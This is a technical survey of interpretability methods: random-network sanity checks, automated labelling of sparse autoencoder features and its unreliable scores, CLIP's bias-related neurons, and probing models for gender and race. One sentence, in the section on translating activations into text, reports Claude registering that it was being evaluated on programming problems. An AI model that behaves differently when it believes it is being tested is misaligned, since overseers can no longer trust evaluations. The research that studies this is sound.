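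Even real features may not transfer well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested features related to whether a question can be answered and found that they worked inconsistently on datasets from other domains. Separately trained SAEs can also differ greatly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, researchers repeatedly trained an SAE with about 131,000 features on part of the model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs, although one older type of SAE was more stable.

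### Explaining networks that have learnt nothing

A researcher can test an interpretation method by applying it to a network with random weights. Such a network has learnt nothing, so if the method produces much the same explanation for it as for a trained model, that explanation cannot be describing what the trained model learnt.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this test well known. A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to show which pixels most influenced a classifier's answer. Many methods compute it from the gradient, which measures how much the answer would change if a pixel changed slightly. For a model that computes 3 × (first input) + 0.5 × (second input), the gradient is (3, 0.5), so the first input matters six times as much as the second. If someone replaces the weights, 3 and 0.5, with random numbers, the map should change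 too.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers, sometimes all at once and sometimes layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained models on images with shuffled labels. According to a later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods, including the popular Guided Backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or training data. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains why people had trusted such maps. A program that only traces the edges in a photograph also produces a sensible-looking picture, because people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

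*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's result depends on the images and the task. The experiments used images that contained more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient method both highlighted the right object and gave maps visibly different from those of a random network. So failing the test on ordinary photographs does not prove that a method ignores the model in every case.

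Researchers still use the test, and methods can pass it clearly. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), randomising an image classifier cut its accuracy from about 92% to 1.5%, and the explanations before and after had zero correlation.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on several versions of each language model in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. These included the normal trained model, the model before training, and two versions in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. One of those two kept the embeddings (each token's starting numbers). As a control, they gave the trained model new random numbers in place of each token's embedding every time the token appeared.

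They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to try to pick out the words that had activated the feature. Labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, and both did far better than the control. Some labels for the random models were plausible-sounding nonsense. One feature activated on the letters "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

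### What random networks keep from their inputs

The features an SAE finds in a random network often reflect real structure in the text. A random layer scrambles the numbers that stand for "papers", but it does so in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still detect the word. The control in Heap and colleagues' experiment broke this regularity, which is why labels failed there. They also show with toy data that multiplying by a random matrix preserves this kind of structure, and that random networks may even strengthen it. They do not determine which effect matters more.

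Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words, although the average label score had not separated them. Most features of the random models activated on only one or a few words, such as "trainers" or "tasks", and single-word features are the easiest to label. Later layers of the trained models had features that covered a wider range of words and still fitted their labels, such as one for economic development. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average label score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models, and they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

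Some methods separate trained models from those with random weights more sharply. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method that reads meanings directly from the individual numbers in a representation. On three language models it scored between 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 when the same models had random weights (guessing would score 0.5). The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between the input embeddings that survive the random layers.

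### Random directions in a trained model

Another kind of control keeps the trained model and randomises the tool. The random directions in the BERT study were an early example. Korznikov and colleagues similarly trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. If the usual scores measured how well an SAE finds a model's real features, these SAEs should have done much worse than ordinary ones.

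They did nearly as well as normal SAEs. Labels for their features predicted activations with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting a concept such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing a fact in the model, for instance so that it places Paris in Japan.

These close results need qualification because the most successful handicapped version was also the least random. It let each direction move away from its random starting point until the cosine between the two fell to 0.8. At that limit, the learnt part of a direction is 0.6 times as long as the whole, so this version could still learn a lot. When the team fixed the directions completely, the editing score for one type of SAE fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the normal version. When they instead randomly fixed which inputs activate each feature,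 only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

A random control can also change how researchers describe a finding. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) studied whether fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example answers, leaves a detectable change in a model's activations. Measured through an SAE, the change was 15.9 standard deviations from ordinary variation between training runs. When the researchers replaced the SAE's directions with random ones, it was 16.4. The change was real, but it was not evidence about the SAE's features, so they decided not to call it an "SAE signature".

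### Treating explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that these are all versions of one statistical problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a thousand tests will produce about fifty false alarms.

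The paper begins with a comparable result for AI. A version of BERT with random weights processed film reviews, and its activations showed apparently significant correlations with whether a review was positive. The paper describes this as the easy case, because a standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. A harder case is a result that is well above chance but no better than a random network would give.

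For this, they propose a direct test. The researcher applies her method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

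The paper applied this test to probes. Probes for sentiment in the trained BERT easily beat guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of the model at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain such information, since much of it is available from the words themselves and survives the random layers. The relevant quantity is therefore how much the trained model adds.

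A third test examined the claim that language models contain a map of the world, using probes trained to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The trained layers raised this figure slightly, while random layers reduced it to about 38%. The model had learnt something about geography beyond what its embeddings held, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

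For place names, the comparison model kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, which isolates what those layers contribute. An auditor who recovers gender from a hiring model's later layers would want the same comparison, because word embeddings already carry gender associations and random layers would probably pass many of them on.

Shuffling the answers, a common alternative, can make the test far too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve equations from physics, where the quantities of interest vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, so every quantity the paper examined passed easily. The paper also compares its networks with untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations.

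*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat every explanation as an estimate. They would specify which questions about the model an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. They would then report how uncertain the result is and whether other explanations fit equally well.

The paper illustrates the last point with a model in which two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off either part alone doesn't change the output, so "the model uses only A", "the model uses only B" and "the model uses both" all fit. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are equally simple. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out "the model uses only B". Doing the same to B rules out "the model uses only A".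 Until someone runs these tests, all three explanations remain possible. Similarly, after the Quora search, "song titles" and the grammatical form of the questions fitted neuron 221 about equally well.

Some researchers prefer to fix each method as its faults are found. The paper argues that many fixes so far, such as limiting the power of probes or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. Others hold that a network really implements one particular algorithm and that the task is to find it. The paper does not dispute this, but it points out that recovering the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out.

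Outperforming a random network is also a weak test. A trained model can do so with both the label "immigrants" and the label "regulation", so the comparison cannot show which label is right. The paper exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses. "Song titles" was a reasonable hypothesis about neuron 221, and a search of a second corpus showed that it was incomplete.

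## How neurons and features get their labels, and what the labels leave out

The BERT researchers could compare neuron 221 across several corpora because they were studying only a few dozen units. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual size of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as 16,384 to 262,144 features, far too many for people to examine one by one. Language models therefore now write most labels and also grade them.

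### Writing a label and grading it

OpenAI researchers introduced automated labelling for single neurons in 2023, and others soon extended it to SAE features. A program collects short passages that activate the neuron or feature, often ten to twenty of them, and gives them to a language model called the explainer, which writes a label such as "plural nouns". A second language model, the scorer, then uses only the label to predict which new passages activate the neuron or feature. The label's score rises with the accuracy of these predictions.

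Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four ways of doing this:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations.
- In detection, it sorts whole passages into those that activate the unit and those that don't.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some words marked and judges whether those words are the ones that activate the unit.
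- In purity scoring, it rates how well each passage fits the label, and the score is high if the best-fitting passages have the highest activations.

Suppose a feature activates only on reports of teenagers committing crimes. In a corpus of 10,000 passages, 100 mention teenagers, and 20 of those are such reports. The explainer reads some of the 20 and labels the feature "teenagers".

A detection test might use five passages that activate the feature and five random ones that don't. The scorer answers "yes" whenever a passage mentions teenagers, so it gets the five crime reports right. The random passages will probably be about football or recipes, so it gets those right too. The label scores lower only if the random five include one of the 80 passages that mention teenagers without any crime, which has about a 4% chance of happening. So "teenagers" nearly always scores ten out of ten, although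 the feature doesn't activate on four in every five passages about teenagers.

The score depends on which non-activating passages the test includes:

| Label | Against random passages | Against other passages about teenagers | Against reports of crimes by adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| "teenagers" | 10/10 | 5/10 | 10/10 |
| "crime" | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| "teenagers committing crimes" | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

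A score of five out of ten is no better than guessing. Testing on random passages cannot distinguish the three labels, and each harder test identifies only one of the two bad ones.

The missing words matter to anyone checking the model for stereotypes. An auditor who searched the labels for "crime" would miss this feature. Another auditor, who saw it activate on a news story, might conclude that the model had only registered someone's age.

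### Scores that change with the examples drawn

Scores are also unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues used about 250 features in each experiment, from SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. For each change, they calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature kept its score, and a value near 0 (or slightly below, by chance) means a feature's score in one run does not help predict its score in the next.

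| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

(The first number in each pair is for Pythia, the second for Apertus.)

Rewording a label made little difference to its score except in fuzzing, but drawing a new random sample from the same corpus reshuffled the scores almost completely. With every method except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample did not reliably overlap with the ten highest-scoring in another. The labels stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot, so a researcher who compared only the labels would not have noticed the change in scores.

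Averages over many features were more stable. The average detection score for Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora. A published average may therefore be repeatable even though the score for any one label is nearly random. Changing the corpus also changed the scores. Some of that variation may be legitimate, since a feature can be specific to one kind of text, but this doesn't explain why scores vary when only the random draw changes.

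### DECODE: who is at fault when a label fails?

A low score can mean that the explainer described the feature badly or that the feature had no clear meaning to describe. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool, to help experts tell these causes apart. They applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE for Google's model Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 activating examples, five from each of four bands of activation strength, from weak to strong. Each feature also had three labels, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and three scores for each label.

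Three interpretability experts each spent about two hours sorting some of the features into five categories by hand. A classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

| Category | What it means | Features per expert | Of these, sorted by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels fit the examples | 7,319–8,403 | 40–61 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123–7,613 | 16–25 |
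| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70–1,187 | 3–6 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 243–731 | 2–3 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 18–57 | 14–26 |

The label "teenagers" would count as missed context. Estimates put that category at only 1.5% to 4.5% of the features, but they are very weak because each expert found only two or three cases by hand and the classifier extrapolated from them. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier's decisions scored between 0.23 and 0.29, and the experts' own decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The reference set is not an independent truth either, because one of the researchers compiled it after reading the reasoning of a language model, Claude Opus 4.8.

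The experts agreed that noisy activation was by far the most common failure. This suggests the problem lies more with the SAE than with the explainers. A better prompt would not help, because no label can accurately summarise examples that have nothing in common.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the features by fixed score thresholds, with no human judgement. On the reference set, this method recognised only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well-explained. The experts recognised between 67% and 87% of the noisy features in their sessions.

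Kim and colleagues want people involved partly because the automated process is circular. A language model writes the label, a language model grades it, and nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. Explainers also have expectations from their training about what a text is likely to be about, and Kim and colleagues say this is why different explainers often contradict each other. Using several explainers helps only if their errors differ. If all three are inclined to summarise a crime report as "teenagers", they will agree on that label, and a scorer with the same inclination is unlikely to mark it down. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases. Their own set-up was also partly circular, since Llama graded labels that it had written, although they argue that asking it to classify texts rather than judge quality limits any favouritism.

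People are not immune to a suggested label either. One of the experts read the machine-written descriptions before looking at the examples and later had to reverse three judgements, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first answer one sees. The two who began with the examples did not have this problem. (With three people, this is more of a warning than a result.)

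### One label, many features

The experts also noticed a kind of failure that showed up only when two features were compared, because each label looked right by itself. One feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studied a related problem: many features have the same label. The paper analysed 722 features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Researchers had labelled these features by hand, using only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features across 18 layers, and "she" applied to ten, all in the same part of one model. If a researcher says that a model relies on "the 'she' feature", readers therefore can't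 tell which of the ten it is.

McCann also measured the ambiguity in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Identifying one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits (log₂ 722). The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, about 70% of what is needed. That leaves 2.85 bits, so a reader who knows only the label typically still has to choose among about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

The labels were often true but incomplete. Researchers had added notes to some of the "plural nouns" features to record, for example, that one activated in algebra and another in scientific writing. A directory that displays only the labels leaves out the context that distinguishes these features.

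Ordinary scoring cannot detect this, because the label "plural nouns" can score highly for two features that activate on much the same texts. McCann proposes a test in which the scorer compares a text that activates only the feature in question with a text that activates only a similar one. A label that fits both features equally well would score 0.5, which is chance. He also suggests dividing a label's score by the number of features that share the label, which takes less computation but seems too blunt. It would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101 even where the label is accurate and the model represents plural nouns at many depths.

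The 82.1% figure should not be applied to SAEs in general. Nearly all of the most common labels in this collection concern singular and plural, so the features come from a narrow area where repeats are likely. McCann expects labels written by language models to repeat at least as often, because these models also tend to produce short, general phrases, but he did not test any.

### Features that miss what their labels cover

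When a feature labelled "teenagers" doesn't activate on most texts about teenagers, either the label is too broad or the feature is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested the second possibility without using the label. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. If the examples were all about watermelons, it might write about a watermelon-eating contest. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

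In an SAE with about a million features, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 in an automated test. Of these, 82 (about 6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

The generated texts might have failed to activate the features because they were poor imitations, so the researchers asked people to compare the texts without knowing where they came from. Raters judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating examples. The features evidently failed to activate on texts that people would expect to activate them.

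Most features did well, but Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that stopped responding when the examples were shortened. This removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. The 6% figure therefore covers only features that were common and probably simpler than average.

Average sensitivity was lower in bigger SAEs, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a mathematics feature may stop activating on algebra once the SAE has a separate algebra feature, even though people would still label the first one "mathematics".

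The study also produced some incidental evidence against automated labels. In early trials, adding a feature's label to the instructions made the generated texts less likely to activate that feature. Tian and colleagues attributed this to the labels being too general.

### Three neurons in CLIP

People, rather than an explainer model, wrote the best-known labels that concern social groups. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI announced in early 2021, learnt to match pictures with captions from the internet. Since many pictures contain writing, it also learnt to read, and some of its neurons respond both to a thing and to a picture of the word for it.

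Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined neurons near the end of CLIP's image encoder. They looked at the photographs and printed words that activated each neuron most, and at synthetic images optimised to activate it. They chose labels after viewing hundreds of such images, far more evidence than an explainer usually gets.

In a blog post about the study, OpenAI cited three neurons as signs of bias. It described neuron 1895 as a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, and neuron 395 as an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America. It also reported that neuron 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

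The association with terrorism has the most support. Goh and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to printed words such as "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". They also compared the whole layer's activations for "Terrorist" with those for other words, after subtracting the average for 10,000 English words to remove what all pictures of black text on white have in common. Apart from words that contain "terror", the closest was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. This is good evidence that CLIP had learnt the prejudice, because it doesn't depend on how anyone labels a single neuron.

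They report that the immigration neuron responds to Latin America on a map and to the names of Latin American countries. They warn that a neuron can respond weakly to part of a map by accident, and recommend checking several maps as well as place names.

OpenAI's post describes neuron 1257 in a single sentence, without numbers, and compares the finding to earlier incidents in which other photo-tagging systems made the same association. A neuron can respond to two things because they share a visual property or because it performs two separate functions. Synthetic images can often distinguish these cases, according to Goh and colleagues, but the post does not say which applies to neuron 1257. A classifier that relied on the neuron could insult people in either case, but the remedy might differ.

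The wording of the labels varies too. The blog post describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism. The paper apparently calls the same neuron a "terrorism" neuron that responds to the Middle East, and elsewhere a "terrorism/Islam" neuron. The first name suggests a neuron for a region that has acquired a prejudiced association, the second suggests a neuron for violence that has become associated with a place, and the third equates a religion with violence. The paper also uses the names "immigration", "Immigration/Mexico" and "illegal immigration", apparently for a single neuron. The same activations could support any of these names, but the names give readers rather different ideas of what the model has learnt.

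### What the CLIP names leave out

Readers can learn little about weaker activations from any of these names. Goh and colleagues studied a neuron for part of Africa by sorting over 400 images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, were mostly related to people's ethnicity. Someone naming the neuron from its top images would call it "Africa", but most of the time it is active, it is apparently responding to what people look like. OpenAI's post has no such breakdown for the three neurons it names.

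A neuron's name also doesn't show how often the neuron responds to what it is named for. Over 90% of the images that activated another neuron most strongly were related to Donald Trump, but Goh and colleagues point out that their charts can't show what share of all pictures of Trump activate it. Similarly, knowing that neuron 1895 responds to words about Islam does not show how many pictures of Muslims activate it, or how strongly.

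The names also don't describe the neurons' effect on CLIP's outputs. Labels based on activating examples never do, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) makes this point about SAE features. Goh and colleagues say that a neuron for a sensitive topic does not necessarily make a network prejudiced. A neuron for hateful content could help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that rebuts it. But Goh and colleagues did find some worrying links closer to the output. The image neurons that count towards a match with the sentence "I feel pressured" included one for Asian culture, and those for "confident" included one for overweight people.

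The findings were still worth publishing. The researchers found these associations by browsing, whereas a probe would have required them to think of each one first. Goh and colleagues call such neurons a warning sign, and suggest that the same approach might reveal biases that get less attention, such as a bias against parents that a child's drawing in the background could trigger. OpenAI also released the model's weights and a catalogue of images for every neuron, so that others could check the labels. The report on neuron 1257, though thin, gave anyone planning to use CLIP on photographs of people a specific, serious fault to test for. Readers go wrong only if they treat the neurons' names as measurements of how CLIP behaves.

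### Do labels reflect the labeller's culture?

Labels very likely depend on who writes them, but there is little direct evidence of this. The Africa neurons are one of the few concrete cases. Goh and colleagues suspected that three of them differed in interesting ways but wrote that they "lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate their subtleties". They call the one they studied most closely the East Africa neuron, yet according to the caption of its chart, it responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa. Somebody from the region might well have chosen another name.

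Beyond such anecdotes, there are mostly assertions. Kim and colleagues state that explainers carry linguistic biases but do not measure any. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, warns that labels from language models are highly sensitive to the prompt and that people are prone to confirmation bias, but it does not present either point as a result. Van der Ben and colleagues did show that changing the explainer changes the scores, but their comparison of Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini did not test for effects of culture.

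None of these studies compared the labels that people from different countries, or explainers trained mainly on different languages, gave to the same activating examples. That experiment would be inexpensive. Until someone runs it, the claim that labels reflect the labeller's stereotypes is a reasonable suspicion with little evidence to support it.

The evidence about language is better, although it concerns the features and not the people or models that label them. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one alphabet into the other without changing a word. He ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Google's Gemma 3 27B. He then selected features that activated on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described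 a topic, such as "Olympic athletes". If the label is right, such a feature should also activate on the same sentence in Serbian.

In the deepest layer he tested, the features did not respond to 7.3% of reworded English sentences, 25.6% of sentences in Serbian written in Latin script, and 34.6% of those in Cyrillic. For example, the "Olympic athletes" feature responded to every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

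Karne acknowledges that the comparison with English somewhat exaggerates the problem, because he chose the features for responding to English and Russian. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this flaw. The words and meaning are identical, and the features still missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin script. Labels from two different explainers gave almost the same ratio, so he concludes that the fault lies in the features. He suggests that the cause is the rarity of Serbian Cyrillic in training data, which fits the pattern, but he did not test this directly.

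The labels were mostly accurate for the examples they came from, but they did not show where they stopped applying. An auditor who monitors a feature labelled "violent content" could miss more violent content in Serbian than in English and could not tell this from the label. Karne suggests drawing activating examples from several languages. A more general feature might also activate when the labelled one does not, in which case the model would still have represented the content.

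### Translating activations into text

A newer approach doesn't give each unit a fixed label. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that translates the activations inside its model Claude into readable text. Each translation describes the model's internal state at one point in one text, so it doesn't have to fit everything a feature responds to, the way a label does. This avoids giving 101 features the same name, and a translation can mention context that a three-word label would leave out.

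But a language model still writes the translations, and fluent sentences are easy to believe. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that in 26% of cases on one set of programming problems, the translations showed Claude registering that it was being evaluated. It also cautions that translations can contain false claims and can change with the layer they come from. It advises auditors to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means before reporting them. Karne adds that a translation tool, like a label, may work on the kinds of input used to build it but not on others, without any sign of failure.

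## What it shows when a model encodes gender or race

A researcher who labels a unit has to guess its meaning from examples, whereas one who uses a probe first chooses an attribute, such as gender, and then tests whether she can recover it from the model's representations. Many audits for gender and race bias rely on probes. But a successful probe shows less about a model than it seems to, and a failed one may show nothing.

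### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hiring model encodes gender. She runs 1,000 CVs, half from women and half from men, through the model and records its representation of each one at a chosen layer. She then trains a probe, usually a logistic regression, on 800 of these representations. Logistic regression multiplies each number in a representation by a weight and adds up the results. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the probe's weights, until women's CVs tend to get higher totals than men's. Finally, she tests the probe on the other 200 CVs to check that it hasn't merely memorised the first 800.

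Researchers often report the result as an AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman's CV a higher total than a randomly chosen man's CV. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A high AUC can still come from the probe rather than the representation, because a flexible probe can memorise which words go with which labels. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed an early remedy called the control task. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them, and its success on the real task is then weaker evidence about what the representation encodes.

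Control tasks help establish that a model encodes an attribute, but not that the model uses it, because the probe has its own weights. The model's last layer combines the same activations with different weights, and the attribute may cancel out.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about medical images: a probe may be able to recover a patient's sex from a model's representations whether or not sex affects the model's disease predictions. As a toy example, suppose a model represents each X-ray with two numbers and adds them to get a disease score. A woman's X-ray is represented as (3, 1) and a man's as (1, 3), so both score 4. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 2 for the woman and −2 for the man. If other patients follow the same pattern, the probe recovers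 sex perfectly, yet sex makes no difference to the disease score. Suppose instead that the woman's representation is (3, 3) and the man's is (1, 1). A probe can again recover sex perfectly, but the woman now scores 6 and the man 2, even though they are equally ill.

The probe's AUC is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish a harmless model from a harmful one. Glocker and colleagues compare a probe to a diagnostic test that detects every real case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. This comparison overstates the probe's reliability, because a probe can also miss an attribute if the researcher has too little data.

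### When a probe finds nothing

Hai and Li describe an auditor who probes one model for gender on three sets of text. On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", she gets an AUC of 1.0. On a realistic collection of texts, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, she gets 0.70. On a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer mentions, she gets 0.55, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Depending on which texts she used, she could report that the model has a lot of gender information, a moderate amount or none.

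Their theory explains the three results with two quantities. The separation, s, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations along the direction that best separates them. The share of texts that carry any demographic evidence, such as the word "she", is α. The best AUC that any probe can reach is then

AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its average.

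Each term covers one possible case when you draw a text from each group. With probability α², both texts carry evidence. Their scores differ by s on average, and since the difference between two scores varies √2 times as much as a single score, the probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). With probability 2α(1 − α), only one text carries evidence. In the theory, the other text falls halfway between the groups, so the scores differ by only s/2 on average. With probability (1 − α)², neither text carries evidence, and the probe ranks them no better than chance.

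For s = 8, the terms add up as follows:

| Share of texts with evidence (α) | Both carry it | One carries it | Neither carries it | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.419 | 0.245 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.405 | 0.59 |

The model is the same in every row. Moving the groups further apart would hardly raise the AUC, which at α = 0.3 cannot exceed 0.755 however large s becomes. This limit applies to every possible classifier, so a more complicated probe would not help either.

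Hai and Li tested the formula on six language models, including four sizes of GPT-2, for gender, race, religion and age. When every text carried a marker, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUC of 1.000, although s ranged from about 8 to about 40. With markers in 30% of 300 texts, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, slightly below the theoretical maximum, as expected for probes trained on limited data.

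The perfect scores provide very little evidence about prejudice. Any model that can read English has to distinguish "he" from "she", so a probe that separates the two sentences about doctors is detecting the pronoun. We also can't use perfect scores to rank models, because every model gets one.

### The detection threshold

A useless probe rarely has an AUC of exactly 0.5. With n test texts, half from each group, its AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). For 100 texts that is 0.058, so the auditor's 0.55 was less than one standard deviation above chance.

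A real signal has to stand out from this variation. When the signal is weak, the smallest share of marked texts that an audit can detect is approximately

α\* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(s√n)

z₁ depends on how many false alarms the auditor will accept, and z₂ on how sure she wants to be of catching a real signal. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 0.84. Because n is under a square root, she needs four times as many texts to halve the threshold.

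For widely separated groups such as s = 8, this shortcut is too optimistic, and the threshold depends almost entirely on n. Under the full AUC formula with the same two targets, an audit of 100 texts needs markers in about 16% of them, an audit of 300 in about 9%, and an audit of 1,000 in about 5%. These figures assume the best possible probe. In Hai and Li's tests on artificial data, trained probes needed markers in roughly 2 to 2.5 times as many texts as the theory required.

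Below the threshold, the result will usually be the same whether a model encodes gender strongly or not at all, so Hai and Li want auditors to report it as "underpowered". Auditors can use the threshold to judge whether a probe's failure means anything, just as they can use control tasks to check whether its success is genuine.

The theory assumes that the representations of marked texts form two bell-shaped clusters with the same spread, and that markers are equally common in both groups. It also assumes that unmarked texts lie midway between the clusters and contain no information about the group. Each attribute has only two values, such as Christian or Muslim, and the texts are in English.

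The assumption about unmarked texts is the weakest. Hai and Li trained a gender probe only on sentences with gender markers, then applied it to 160 unmarked sentences about occupations. It separated stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. This is better evidence of a stereotype than a perfect score on "he" and "she", though it covers only 16 occupations. Counting pronouns can therefore understate how much gender information a text carries.

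The sentences in the main tests also came from templates. When Hai and Li had a language model rephrase them more naturally, s fell by about half or more. For gender in Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. Audits of ordinary text may therefore need more data than the template results suggest.

### Race in medical images

The difference between encoding information and using it matters a great deal in medicine, where a model may detect something about patients that their doctors can't see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained image models to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. For some kinds of scan, they had data only on Black and White patients. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. Models trained on one hospital's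 chest X-rays also worked on those from other hospitals. Radiologists generally believe they can't do this task.

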